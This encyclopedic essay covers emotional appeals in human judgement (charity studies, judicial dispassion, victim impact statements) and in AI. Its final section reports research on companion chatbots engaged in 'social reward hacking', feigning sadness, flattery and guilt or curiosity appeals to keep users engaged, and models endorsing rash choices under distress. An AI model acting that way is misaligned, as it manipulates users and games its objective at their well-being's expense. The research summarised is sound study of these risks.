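# Emotional appeals and human judgement, and how AI systems exploit them or are swayed by them

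## How feelings enter a judgement

An emotional appeal is an attempt to change a judgement by arousing or displaying emotion, whether or not it also gives reasons. Charities, lawyers, salespeople and children all make them. Aristotle listed stirring an audience's emotions as one of the means of persuasion. Today psychologists, economists and legal scholars study how such appeals work and when they mislead.

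A charity letter is a simple case. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, gave people at an American university a letter asking for money for Save the Children. One version included a picture of a girl, Rokia, and described her as a desperately poor seven-year-old from Mali who faced severe hunger or even starvation. According to the letter, any money the reader gave would go to her and change her life for the better. The letter gives the reader a reason to donate, since a child is hungry and money would help. It also evokes sympathy, and the two are hard to separate because the girl's hunger both supplies the reason and moves the reader.

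Emotion can also influence a decision through an *emotional display*, which is emotion that a person or a machine shows, such as tears, anger or remorse, whether felt or feigned. People can also feel an emotion without displaying it. Maroney (2016), in *Emotion in the Behavior and Decision Making of Jurors and Judges*, retells the account of a Minnesota judge who felt he was about to cry when a mother described thinking that her son would die. He composed himself because judges are "not supposed to cry on the bench". Another route is *affective framing*, which means presenting the same facts in words, images or stories that arouse a different feeling, such as calling the estate tax a "death tax".

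The judge felt *integral* emotion, meaning emotion caused by the matter before him. *Incidental* emotion comes from elsewhere. Maroney's examples are a juror's anger at a rude fellow juror, anxiety about missed work and disgust at a dirty courtroom. Few people would defend letting such feelings count, but she cites evidence that they still influence people who know the feelings have nothing to do with the case. Integral emotion is harder to dismiss, because a jury horrified by gruesome injuries may have to decide how bad those injuries are.

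### Routes from a feeling to a decision

Feelings enter a judgement most directly through the *affect heuristic*, a rule of thumb in which people rely on a quick feeling of good or bad, like or dislike, instead of weighing the considerations. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed the idea. Suppose a reader sees Rokia's picture and at once feels sympathy. It is difficult to work out how much good five dollars would do in Mali compared with anything else it could buy. The reader instead concludes from the strength of the sympathy that the gift is worth making, and comes up with reasons afterwards, if anyone asks. Small and colleagues suspect that most donors decide roughly like this and never calculate the expected benefit of a donation. Even professional judges seem open to it, since in experiments that Maroney describes, liking or disliking a party shifted their answers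 to purely legal questions.

A related account, which psychologists call "feelings as information", holds that people treat a feeling as evidence about whatever they are judging, so it should influence them less once they learn that it is irrelevant. For example, an interviewer who realises that the weather caused their gloomy mood should stop counting that mood against a job applicant. But incidental emotions still affect people who know their source, which suggests that this correction is partial at best.

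Both accounts place feelings on a single line from bad to good. Anger and sadness are close together on that line but affect judgement differently, and *appraisal theories* try to explain why. According to these theories, an emotion comes with an interpretation of what has happened, who or what caused it, and how certain it all is. This interpretation then carries over into the next judgement. Van Kleef and De Dreu (2010), in *Longer-term consequences of anger expression in negotiation*, describe anger in these terms. A person whose goals are frustrated blames somebody else and tends to "move against" the source of the frustration. Sadness follows a loss and need not involve blaming anyone.

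Studies with mock jurors, research participants who decide a simulated case, fit this pattern. In the work that Maroney reviews, experimenters put participants into an emotional state and then gave them a juror's task. Angry participants were more certain, analysed the information less systematically, relied more on superficial cues and considered fewer factors. Sad participants were more cautious and sceptical, and they spotted inconsistencies in testimony better than participants in a neutral state. So a lawyer who makes a jury angry on a victim's behalf may affect its reasoning quite differently from a lawyer who makes it sad, even if both describe the same injury. These are laboratory results from laypeople with nothing at stake, and a real trial provokes many emotions in no particular order.

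Feelings also affect judgement through attention and memory. People tend to notice and recall material that matches their current emotion, which psychologists call mood congruence. An angry juror more readily notices who was responsible and how undeserved the harm was, and a person in a low mood finds it easier to recall other sad events. So emotion can change which facts a person uses to decide, even when the evidence stays the same. Maroney describes how this can feed on itself. A juror concludes that a defendant caused an accident and becomes angry at the defendant. The anger affects how the juror takes in the evidence about the victim's losses, making them look larger, which makes the juror angrier. Part of the anger is therefore a result of the judgement rather than its original cause, which makes it difficult to say afterwards how much the anger influenced the judgement.

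The effects described so far begin with the decider's own feeling, but many emotional appeals begin with someone else's. Van Kleef (2009), in *How emotions regulate social life*, set out the "emotions as social information" (EASI) model to explain how one person's display of emotion changes another person's behaviour. The model has two paths. In the first, the observer infers from the display what the other person feels, wants and is likely to do. In the second, the observer reacts emotionally, for instance by catching the emotion or by coming to like or dislike the person who shows it.

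The paths can lead to opposite behaviour, and anger is the standard example. A negotiator facing an angry counterpart may infer that the other side has tough limits and ask for less to avoid a breakdown. The same negotiator may also feel unfairly treated, become angry in return and ask for more to get even. In a bargaining experiment by Van Kleef and De Dreu, students formed a worse impression of an angry partner but still demanded less of that partner the next time they met, so the inference had the stronger effect on their demands.

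Which path dominates depends partly on how thoroughly the observer is thinking. According to *Gerben A. Van Kleef*, an article on his work in the online magazine Emotion Researcher, inferences predict behaviour better when people process information deeply, and emotional reactions predict it better when processing is shallow. Time pressure and a preference for quick decisions both make processing shallower. A caseworker with an afternoon to review one file might therefore respond to someone's tears mainly through inference, while one with sixty files to review in the same time might respond mainly through emotional reaction.

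### When a display is evidence

The inferential path only makes sense if emotional displays carry information. They often do, and legal systems sometimes rely on this. American courts generally refuse to hear a statement from somebody who cannot be cross-examined, but they make an exception for an "excited utterance", a statement made under the stress of a startling event. Bandes (2016), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in the Law?*, explains that the rule's drafters thought a person in that state is not reflecting and is therefore less likely to deceive. But she points out that stress also distorts perception and clouds memory, so an excited statement can be sincere and wrong.

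A display is evidence of a condition if it occurs more often when the condition is present than when it is absent. The further apart those two rates are, the stronger the evidence.

Imagine that an official at a relief fund receives 100 requests, and that 40 of them come from people in serious need. Before reading a request, then, the official should give it a 40% chance of being serious (the *prior* probability). A distressed plea comes from 60% of the serious cases and from 20% of the others. That makes 24 distressed pleas from people in serious need and 12 from everyone else. Of the 36 distressed pleas in total, 24 are serious, or 67%. Written as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

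P(serious, given a plea) = (0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.24 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.67

The official who takes distress into account is not being sentimental here. Ignoring it would mean throwing away good evidence.

Now suppose that convincing distress becomes easy to imitate, and the share of non-serious cases with a distressed plea rises from 20% to 55%. People in serious need still send 24 distressed pleas, but the others now send 33. Of these 57 pleas, 24 (42%) are serious, so a distressed plea barely raises the official's estimate above the 40% that applied before reading anything. A calm request also becomes less informative, because the chance that it reflects serious need rises from 25% (16 of 64 cases) to 37% (16 of 43), which is closer to that same 40%.

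An official who misses the change will still treat every distressed plea as two-thirds likely to be serious, and so will expect 38 serious cases among the 57 when there are only 24. Judging by feeling offers no obvious way to correct this error. A good imitation of distress looks real, so the official's sympathy may be just as strong as it was when distress was a more reliable sign of a serious case.

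In real cases, people who judge displays of emotion rarely know the two rates and may be badly wrong about them. Jurors in American death penalty cases assume that they can read remorse from a defendant's face and posture, and a perceived lack of remorse is one of the main factors that lead them to choose a death sentence. Yet according to Bandes, there is no evidence that anyone can identify remorse this way, and a good deal of evidence that the defendant's age, race or mental disability distorts such judgements. Observers can also err by treating the absence of a display as proof. Investigators often expect a rape victim to be hysterical shortly after the crime and doubt one who is calm, although victims react in many different ways and shock can leave a person outwardly flat. Bandes cites a woman who was charged with perjury after reporting a rape, largely because she had shown so little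 emotion.

### The identifiable victim effect

Rokia's letter comes from the best-known research on affective framing in charity. The *identifiable victim effect* is the supposed tendency to give more to one specific victim than to victims who appear only as statistics. In the first experiment by Small and colleagues, 121 people received five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, along with an envelope and a letter about hunger in Africa. Some read about Rokia. Others read figures from the charity's website, including that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children and that over 11 million people in Ethiopia needed immediate food assistance. Participants could then privately put any of the money in the envelope as a donation. Half had first read a short lesson about the effect. Among those who had not, people who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on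 average, and people who read the statistics gave $1.17.

In a further experiment with 159 people, the gap was similar: people gave $2.38 on average after reading about Rokia and $1.14 after reading the figures. Those who read a third letter, with both Rokia and the figures, gave only $1.43. If donors were responding to information about need, more of it should not have made them less generous, so the researchers concluded that the figures had weakened donors' reliance on sympathy.

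The evidence that sympathy was responsible is weaker than the donations suggest. Participants in the first experiment rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the two letters. Feelings and donations were more strongly correlated for Rokia's letter (0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39), but with about thirty people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The donations could also be explained without emotion. People respond more readily to proportions than to absolute numbers, so ten deaths in a community of 200 seem worse than ten deaths in a country of many millions. Rokia is one victim out of one, so a gift to her deals with the whole problem as the letter presents it.

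The two letters also present slightly different facts, since only one gives a name, an age and a face, and readers may be responding to those details. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had tried to avoid this problem. In a field experiment for the housing charity Habitat for Humanity, they told some people that the family who would get a house "has been selected" and others that it "will be selected". Neither group learned anything about the family. Donations were higher among people told that the family had already been selected. This is a much cleaner test of identification itself, but it is very different from showing donors a photograph of a hungry child.

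*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier and colleagues, 2024) reports a large replication and extension of the Rokia study that found no support for the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, the entry for the original study in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication attempt and classes it as failed. In the original study, the type of letter accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations (a partial eta-squared of .06). Maier and colleagues estimated 0%, with a 95% confidence interval that reached no higher than 0.3%.

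The identifiable victim effect has failed other tests too. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports on a working paper from VU Amsterdam, not yet peer reviewed, that checked which findings about giving survive independent testing. The effect did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Asking people directly for money did hold up, and so did "unit asking", in which the fundraiser has donors consider helping one person before they decide how many to help. Although the identifiable victim effect has lost much of its support, Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, calls it "one of the most robust findings in moral psychology". The effect is a clear example of affective framing, but it is weak evidence that such framing changes what people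 do, and a claim about emotional appeals that rests on it alone should carry little weight.

Raiyan studies whether language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, also favour the identifiable victim. This question concerns one of two ways AI bears on emotional appeals, in which people can use appeals to steer AI systems or the decisions that other people make with the help of those systems. In the other, AI systems can influence people's feelings by writing appeals, choosing frames and producing displays of emotion at very little cost.

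## Should feelings count in a decision? Two views

An emotional appeal that changes a decision is a problem only if the feeling should not have counted. On one long-standing view, people decide well when they put their feelings aside, while on another, feelings carry information that people need to decide well. The question comes up in medicine, charity and everyday life, but lawyers have argued about it most fully because judges have to justify their decisions in public.

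In 2009, President Obama said that he wanted a Supreme Court justice with empathy, and some critics accused him of abandoning the rule of law. His nominee, Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the critics on the principle. "It's not the heart that compels conclusions in cases," she told the Senate. "It's the law." A year later, senators asked his next nominee, Elena Kagan, whether a judge could ever rely on feelings, even in a very close case. She answered that "it's law all the way down". *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) quotes many judges who say the same and very few who disagree.

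### The case for setting feelings aside

The ideal of the dispassionate judge is old. In the seventeenth century, as Maroney notes, Thomas Hobbes wanted judges free of fear, anger, hatred, love and compassion. Modern judges usually make the less extreme claim that they have feelings but keep them out of their rulings. In a 2008 guide for advocates, Justice Antonin Scalia and the writer Bryan Garner called appeals to judges' emotions "misguided" because good judges pride themselves on being rational and suppressing their emotions. This attitude fits well with *formalism*, which means deciding by the legal rule or precedent and disregarding considerations that the rule leaves out.

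One argument for the ideal is that it treats people equally. American federal judges swear to administer justice "without respect to persons". Suppose two tenants each appeal against an eviction one day late. One is a nurse who was caring for a sick child, and the other is rude and owes money to many people. If the deadline has no exception for hardship, a judge who excuses only the nurse has applied different rules to the two tenants. The nurse's story may be a good reason to create one. But the exception should then also cover the rude tenant if he was caring for a sick child, and a judge who goes by sympathy may never ask him.

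Another concern is the effect on people outside the courtroom. When an appeal court answers a new legal question, lower courts have to follow its answer in later cases. If the court stretches the deadline for the nurse, it also stretches it for thousands of tenants and landlords the judges never met. Wistrich and colleagues warn that passing sympathies can shape the law in this way. They also cite the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who worries that judges focus on the details of the case before them even when it is unlike most of the cases their ruling will cover.

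The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a more general argument in *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means feeling what you think another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight that leaves everything outside its beam dark. People tend to empathize with those who are close by, attractive or similar to themselves, and their empathy doesn't grow with the number of people affected. Bloom cites an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, in which participants heard about Sheri, a girl with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed the treatment more. The researchers asked some participants to imagine how Sheri felt, but asked nobody to imagine how the other children felt. Those asked to imagine Sheri's feelings were much more likely to move her up.

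Bloom recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about people's welfare and then working out how best to promote it. He also accepts that it is useful to understand what others feel. His argument therefore counts against sharing the feelings of whoever happens to be in view, but not against all feeling in decisions. The bias he describes is a particular danger in court, where, as Wistrich and colleagues point out, judges may well feel more empathy for litigants whose political or cultural views they share.

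Another argument is about authority. In 1990 the legal scholar Owen Fiss, quoted by Bandes, wrote that emotions are "inconsistent with the very norms that govern and legitimate the judicial power". Judges are entitled to send people to prison partly because they give reasons that others can check. It is much harder for the losing party to show that a judge felt the wrong amount of pity than to show that the judge misread a statute.

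Even some supporters of the ideal doubted that judges could live up to it. Justice Felix Frankfurter thought that judges must "submerge private feeling" but admitted that they cannot use reason to control feelings they are unaware of. Justice Robert Jackson put dispassionate judges in the same category as Santa Claus and Easter bunnies. Experiments by Wistrich and colleagues with sitting judges support these doubts. But a standard can be worth having even if nobody fully meets it, since a judge who tries to be impartial may come closer than one who does not try. Critics of the ideal therefore need a further argument, and they offer two, that feelings contribute something useful and that trying to exclude them does harm.

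### The case for using feelings

Justice William Brennan made the best-known argument for emotion in judging in his lecture *Reason, Passion, and "The Progress of the Law"* (1988). By "passion" he meant a person's "emotional and intuitive responses to a given set of facts or arguments". He called sensitivity to these responses both inevitable and "desirable" in judging. *Why Choose?* (Maroney, 2015) explains that Brennan described an internal dialogue in which the judge also examines and evaluates the passion, rather than simply following a first reaction.

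Brennan's main example was *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for which he had written the Court's opinion. New York could stop a family's welfare payments before holding a full hearing. A family that depended on welfare could then go weeks without money for food or rent. Repaying the family if it won the hearing would not undo that hardship, so the procedure looked reasonable only on paper. The Court required a hearing before the payments stopped. Brennan said the decision could be seen as "injecting passion into a system whose abstract rationality had led it astray".

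If Brennan was right, emotion drew his attention to a harm that the official procedure had ignored. But *Goldberg* also illustrates the worry about precedent. Wistrich and colleagues note that the case has influenced the law for decades, and if Brennan's sympathy had misled him, his mistake would have had the same influence.

In some cases, the legal question is about feelings. Bandes describes *Safford Unified School District v. Redding* (2009), which concerned the strip search of a thirteen-year-old girl at school. The justices had to decide whether the intrusiveness of the search outweighed the school's interest in safety. At the hearing, many of them seemed to see it as similar to boys changing for sport in a locker room. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only woman on the Court at the time, stressed how degrading it would be for a girl of that age. Psychologists and social workers supported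 her in written submissions, and the Court ruled that the search had gone too far.

A defender of dispassion could reply that the justices only needed to know how the girl felt, not to feel anything themselves. Maroney and a co-author reject this separation in a passage she quotes in *Why Choose?*, asking why anyone would want a judge to perceive more perspectives without also caring about them. Knowing how humiliated the girl was does not settle how much her humiliation should count against the school's interest in safety. A judge has to give it some weight, and people usually do that partly by caring. But a judge can care about the girl without sharing her distress, which is close to what Bloom recommends.

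In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that emotions are judgements about things that matter to us. For example, a person who feels compassion judges that someone's suffering is serious, that the sufferer did not deserve all of it, and that the sufferer's welfare matters. Each of these judgements can be mistaken. The injury may be trivial, the sufferer may have caused it, or the person may feel compassion only for members of their own group. If Nussbaum is right, we can criticise an emotion much as we criticise a belief, and we do not have to choose between obeying it and suppressing it. In *Poetic Justice* (1995), she borrows a test from Adam Smith for which emotions should guide a judge. A judge should rely only on emotions that would be felt by a spectator who cares about the people involved but has no personal stake in the outcome.

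Evidence from brain injuries seems to support the idea that people need emotion to decide well. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes who still did well on intelligence tests but had little emotional response and made bad decisions. One of them spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two dates for his next appointment. When Damasio's team suggested one, he agreed at once. In a card game, such patients kept choosing from decks that offered large wins but lost money overall, while healthy players learned to avoid those decks.

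This research, often cited against the ideal of dispassion, is limited evidence against it. The injuries may have damaged other abilities too, such as learning from losses. The patients also lacked a normal emotional response to their own choices, whereas a dispassionate judge has normal emotions and tries to keep some of them out of a ruling about other people. At most, the research shows that a person without emotions would make a poor judge, not that sympathy for one of the parties makes a ruling better.

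Some argue that dispassion hides emotion without removing it, which could be true even if emotion isn't useful. Maroney writes in *The Persistent Cultural Script of Judicial Dispassion* that calling a judge emotional is "a stinging insult". A judge who expects that insult has good reason to keep quiet about feelings, and perhaps to avoid noticing them. Those feelings may then influence the ruling without anyone checking whether they should. In later work, Maroney argues that judges should regulate their emotions instead of trying to eliminate them, which can mean examining an emotion, changing it or just living with it.

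Bandes adds that people apply the label "emotional" unevenly. In one death penalty case she describes, a juror expressed sympathy for the defendant. The other jurors berated her for being too emotional and told her to sympathise with the victim and his family instead. They were asking her to replace one emotion with another, but called only the first emotional. Judges may tell juries in such cases not to be influenced by sympathy, but the standard instructions do not mention anger or disgust, which these jurors also feel. A rule against emotion favours one side when people enforce it this way.

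Judges can make the same mistake in calm legal language. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on one type of late abortion. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion relied partly on the idea that some women come to regret having had an abortion, though he admitted that there was no reliable data on this. According to Bandes, the available evidence indicated that most women mainly feel relief and cope with any regret. Kennedy's reasoning therefore rested partly on an untested belief about what women feel, and perhaps about what they ought to feel.

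In *Why Choose?*, Maroney applies her criticism to *Heart Versus Head*, whose title sets feelings against the law. She calls this "a false choice". She thinks that its experiments tested only the affect heuristic (quick liking or disliking), and that this is a small part of emotion. People can also "feel slow", she writes. Her example is a judge sentencing a drug addict for fraud. The addict sincerely wants to recover, and his children will go into underfunded foster care if he is imprisoned. His victim is an elderly widow who lost her home. A conscientious judge will feel sorry for several people at once, and probably angry too, with reasons for each emotion. Working out how to do justice to them all takes careful thought.

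Maroney still agrees with much of the case for dispassion. In one of the experiments, judges had to decide whether pasting a false visa into a genuine passport counts as forging an identification card. She accepts that the answer should not depend on whether the person who did it is likeable, but she argues that many legal decisions are not like this one.

### Victim impact statements

The US Supreme Court has ruled both for and against letting jurors hear one kind of emotional material, the *victim impact statement*. This is an account, given to the court before sentencing, of the harm a crime did to the victim or the family. *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) concerned John Booth, who had murdered an elderly couple in their Baltimore home. The prosecutor read the jury a statement based on interviews with the couple's relatives. It described the couple's good qualities, the family's grief and sleeplessness,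 and what the relatives thought of the killer. The jury sentenced Booth to death for one of the murders.

The Court overturned the sentence by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that a death sentence must depend on the defendant's own responsibility and guilt. Killers often know nothing about their victim's family, so the family's grief may have no connection with how blameworthy the killer is. The statement could also make the sentence depend on luck, because some families express grief better than others and some victims leave no family. Powell was troubled by the suggestion that killing an admired person deserves a harsher punishment than killing someone whom people value less. Defendants would also find such statements hard to rebut, since attacking a dead victim's character in front of a jury is rarely a good idea. He thought the relatives' opinions of the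 crime could only inflame the jurors and distract them from the relevant evidence.

Scalia dissented, arguing that the amount of harm affects how much punishment a person deserves, even when the person's state of mind is the same. If a bank robber shoots at a guard and kills him, he may face execution, but if the gun misfires, he may not, although his moral guilt is the same. Scalia also thought it unfair for a jury to hear at length about the hardships that drove a defendant to murder and nothing about the suffering the murder caused.

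Four years later, after two of the five justices in the *Booth* majority had retired, the Court reversed its position by six to three. The case concerned Pervis Payne, who had killed a young mother and her two-year-old daughter in Tennessee and badly wounded her three-year-old son, Nicholas. At the sentencing, Payne's parents, his girlfriend and a psychologist testified on his behalf. Nicholas's grandmother testified that the boy cried for his mother and did not seem to understand why she did not come home.

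In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the harm caused by a crime has long been a legitimate factor in sentencing. States could therefore let juries hear about it, just as juries hear almost anything a defendant offers in mitigation. He denied that the purpose was to rank victims by their worth. A defendant could still challenge a statement so inflammatory that it made the trial fundamentally unfair. The Court also left in place the part of *Booth* that barred relatives' opinions about the crime, the defendant and the proper sentence. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that the evidence had no bearing on the defendant's guilt and served only to make jurors decide by emotion.

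Rehnquist had a good answer to the charge that the grandmother's testimony was merely emotional: it told the jury something true about what Payne had done. His answer to the problem of unequal victims is weaker. Whatever the purpose of the evidence, a jury that hears a moving account of one victim and none of another has more reason to feel that the first death was the greater loss.

### Which feelings, for which question

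The votes in these cases do not match the justices' general statements about emotion. Brennan joined the majority in *Booth* in June 1987, voting to keep the family's grief from the jury. He gave his lecture in praise of passion on 17 September that year, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Justice William Brennan Gives Cardozo Lecture*. Scalia, who later warned lawyers not to appeal to judges' emotions, voted in both cases to let jurors hear about the family's grief. Bandes, a leading critic of the ideal of dispassion, opposed victim impact statements in a 1996 article, *Empathy, Narrative, and Victim Impact Statements*, where she argued that they encourage a desire for vengeance and make it harder for jurors to see the defendant as a human being.

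Each justice's positions are consistent if he thought that some emotions help to answer some questions, though politics could also explain them, since Brennan believed that the death penalty was always unconstitutional and Scalia did not. Scalia could hold that a judge interpreting a statute should ignore sympathy while a jury choosing a punishment needs to grasp the full extent of the harm. He also accepted some emotion in judges, writing in *Liteky v. United States* (1994), which Maroney cites, that evidence heard at trial may properly leave a judge "exceedingly ill disposed" towards a defendant. In an article that Wistrich and colleagues quote, Judge Denny Chin says that empathy has no role in determining what the law is but defends a role for it in sentencing.

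So a feeling can be an accurate response to the facts and still be irrelevant to the question. In the forged visa experiment, one version of the defendant was a father who had entered the country to earn money to save his critically ill daughter. Sympathy for him passes all of Nussbaum's tests, but it has no bearing on whether a visa in a passport is an identification card. If a court convicts him, his motive and the sympathy it arouses become relevant to his sentence.

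People who accept this can still disagree about particular emotions. Nussbaum thinks disgust should have no role in law, because it expresses a wish to be something other than a human animal and has often supported discrimination. Bandes recounts the legal scholar Dan Kahan's reply that disgust helps people recognise conduct the law ought to condemn. Psychologists can find out how disgust affects a juror's verdict, but that alone will not settle whether it makes the verdict better.

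In practice, people may also struggle to let in the relevant feelings and keep out the others. In *California v. Brown* (1987), the Supreme Court approved, by five votes to four, a judge's instruction to jurors in a death penalty case not to be swayed by "mere" sympathy, among other things. The majority thought a reasonable juror would ignore only sympathy that had no basis in the evidence. Justice Brennan, in dissent, thought jurors might hear a ban on all sympathy, including sympathy for the defendant's difficult background, which they were entitled to consider.

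Even a juror who understood the instruction perfectly might not be able to follow it. In *Payne*, the grandmother told jurors how much harm the murders had done, which the Court considered relevant. Her testimony could also have made them angry. Angry jurors tend to consider fewer factors, so they might have given less weight to what Payne's parents and the psychologist said, even though the grandmother did not contradict it. Maroney lists as open questions whether researchers can separate the influence of relevant and irrelevant emotions on real jurors, and whether any instruction could help jurors use only the relevant ones.

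## Does AI make emotional influence more dangerous? Two views

People exploited one another's feelings long before chatbots existed. In romance fraud, for instance, a criminal pretends to love somebody to get their money. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites police figures that put British losses from this crime at more than £94 million in a single year. An AI system that did the same would not be doing anything new, so whether AI makes emotional influence more dangerous depends on how it compares with what people already do to each other. Researchers disagree about that comparison.

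### The worried view

One view is that AI makes emotional influence more dangerous by removing the human limits that have kept it in check. A human fraudster can keep up only a few false romances at a time, and gets tired, bored or careless. Kirk and colleagues quote a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot and compared the experience to having their mind hacked. Human partners sometimes reply slowly or disappear, but the blogger wrote that the AI "will never get tired". In 2024 Character.AI, a platform for chatbot companions, reported receiving 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume.

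Scale matters even if each appeal is weak. Suppose an appeal changes the decision of one listener in a thousand. A person who uses it on 50 people a day will succeed about once every three weeks. A system that uses it in a million conversations a day will succeed about a thousand times daily. So AI could do more harm than human persuaders without being more persuasive in any single conversation.

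An AI system can also tailor its appeals to each person. According to Kirk and colleagues, people feel they are in a relationship when what each side does affects the other, when the conversations build on one another, and when no replacement would do as well. A chatbot that remembers a user's quarrel with a sister and asks about it a week later already meets part of this description. The chatbot doesn't need to feel anything, because the user's perception is enough. People also take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a chatbot that has won someone's affection could influence their decisions more than a stranger making the same arguments.

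Such influence could arise without anybody planning it. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. Kirk and colleagues describe "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social and emotional cues to earn its reward at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. A developer might train a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant, to make conversations last longer. If users stay longer when the chatbot claims to be sad that they are leaving, training will lead it to make that claim more often, even though nobody at the company decided that it should. Flattery may already arise this way, because developers train models partly on human approval and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them.

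A machine can also display emotion without any burden to itself. A friend who weeps at every goodbye becomes exhausted and eventually tries other people's patience, which is one reason tears usually reflect real feeling. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, point out that the user brings real emotional needs to the conversation, while the system has no stake in it and is not vulnerable in return. A user who responds to the chatbot's sadness as if a friend had shown it makes the same mistake as the relief fund official who keeps trusting distressed pleas after they have become easy to imitate.

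Companies may have reasons to encourage attachment. Kirk and colleagues quote the chief executive of Replika, a companion app, who asked of something that is always there and never criticises you, "how can you not fall in love with that?" Ifländer and colleagues warn that companies could exploit loneliness for profit, and cite a European survey in which 35% of respondents felt lonely at least some of the time.

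Competition between companies may not stop companion apps from manipulating their users. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher who studies these apps, thinks users might abandon an app once they notice that it is manipulating them (interviewed in Karpas, 2026, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*). But losing users would penalize only the tactics that users notice, and he considers the ones they miss more pernicious.

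Much of the harm that Ifländer and colleagues describe would build up over weeks or months, as when a recommendation algorithm shows a teenager one self-harm post after another. A safety test that checks one output at a time would miss this harm, because it comes from the whole series of posts. They also describe "affective self-alienation", in which a person's emotional reactions gradually come to reflect the system's influence instead of the person's own history and values. The person may find this hard to detect, because emotions direct attention. For example, somebody who has stopped caring about old friends may also stop noticing that they no longer see them, and this also harms the friends, who may never have used the app.

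Kirk and colleagues add that much of the research on how people interact with computers comes from single sessions, and that such studies may underestimate AI's influence in a long relationship. This criticism is fair, but it is not evidence that the long-term effect is large. It is also hard to study a harm by asking people about it if they cannot notice it.

The worried view also covers people's influence on AI systems. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often answer distress with comfort, concessions or encouragement, so the models may pick up human weaknesses too. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) found that five of six commercial models endorsed rash decisions more strongly when the user expressed distress. An appeal that works on a model may work in every office that uses it, so it can affect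 more cases than an appeal that works on a single caseworker.

### The sceptical view

The sceptical view is more a set of separate arguments than a school of thought, and some of the researchers whose results support it also worry about AI manipulation.

One argument is that people discount emotion when it comes from a machine. A friend's "I'll miss you" is informative because it usually comes from a feeling, and that feeling matters to anyone who cares about the friend. A user who believes that a chatbot has no feelings has no reason to infer one from the same words. In terms of the EASI model, the chatbot's emotional display then can't influence the user's behaviour through inference. The user may still react emotionally, but that reaction need not lead to action, just as people cry at films without trying to help the characters.

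Researchers who study attachment to machines doubt that knowledge protects people in this way. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed something similar with the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy whose digital creature "died" if neglected. Owners knew it was not alive and looked after it anyway. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all chatbot users know they are talking to an AI, but that this "doesn't change how our brain works in response".

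These examples show that people can respond socially to something they know is a machine. But wanting privacy with a program or feeding a digital pet is a smaller response than changing an important decision because of a machine.

Another argument comes from research on persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites large experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that the factual richness of a chatbot's replies did more to persuade people than personalisation or model size. In the paper's own trials, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, the main danger is that the information might be false or one-sided, and the obvious remedy is to check it.

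But facts and feelings are hard to separate, as the letter about Rokia illustrated. A chatbot that supplies twenty true facts about a cruel practice may persuade a reader by making them angry. Akbulut and colleagues tested conversations about public policy, finance and health, and left to future work companionship and romance, where those who hold the worried view expect emotion to matter most.

Audiences may also adapt. The relief fund official can learn that imitation has become common and lower the estimate. A sender who can write appeals easily still has to reach people and hold their attention. If AI makes one charity's letters more moving, it can do the same for every other charity, and donors who receive fifty moving letters may give no more than before.

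However, officials who adapt by discounting distressed pleas also discount the honest ones, which makes it harder for people in serious need to show that they need help. People also have to notice an appeal before they can adapt to it. In De Freitas's research, chatbots that made departing users curious kept them longer than those that made them feel guilty, and users were bad at recognising the appeal to curiosity as manipulation.

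The remaining sceptical argument is that AI models may be less open to emotional appeals than people are. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent in legal cases and ignored sympathy for the defendant, whereas professional judges were open to sympathy. "The AI was a formalist," Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the law school's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* One could conclude that giving such models a larger part in decisions would make emotional appeals less powerful.

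Posner, however, suggests that the models' consistency may be a weakness, since law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges. He adds that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its decision. Sympathy may therefore have influenced an opinion that never mentions it, and researchers have to test for this by changing the facts of the case. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) recommends using AI to support human judges instead of trying to replicate them. A judge who used AI in this way would still be open to emotional appeals.

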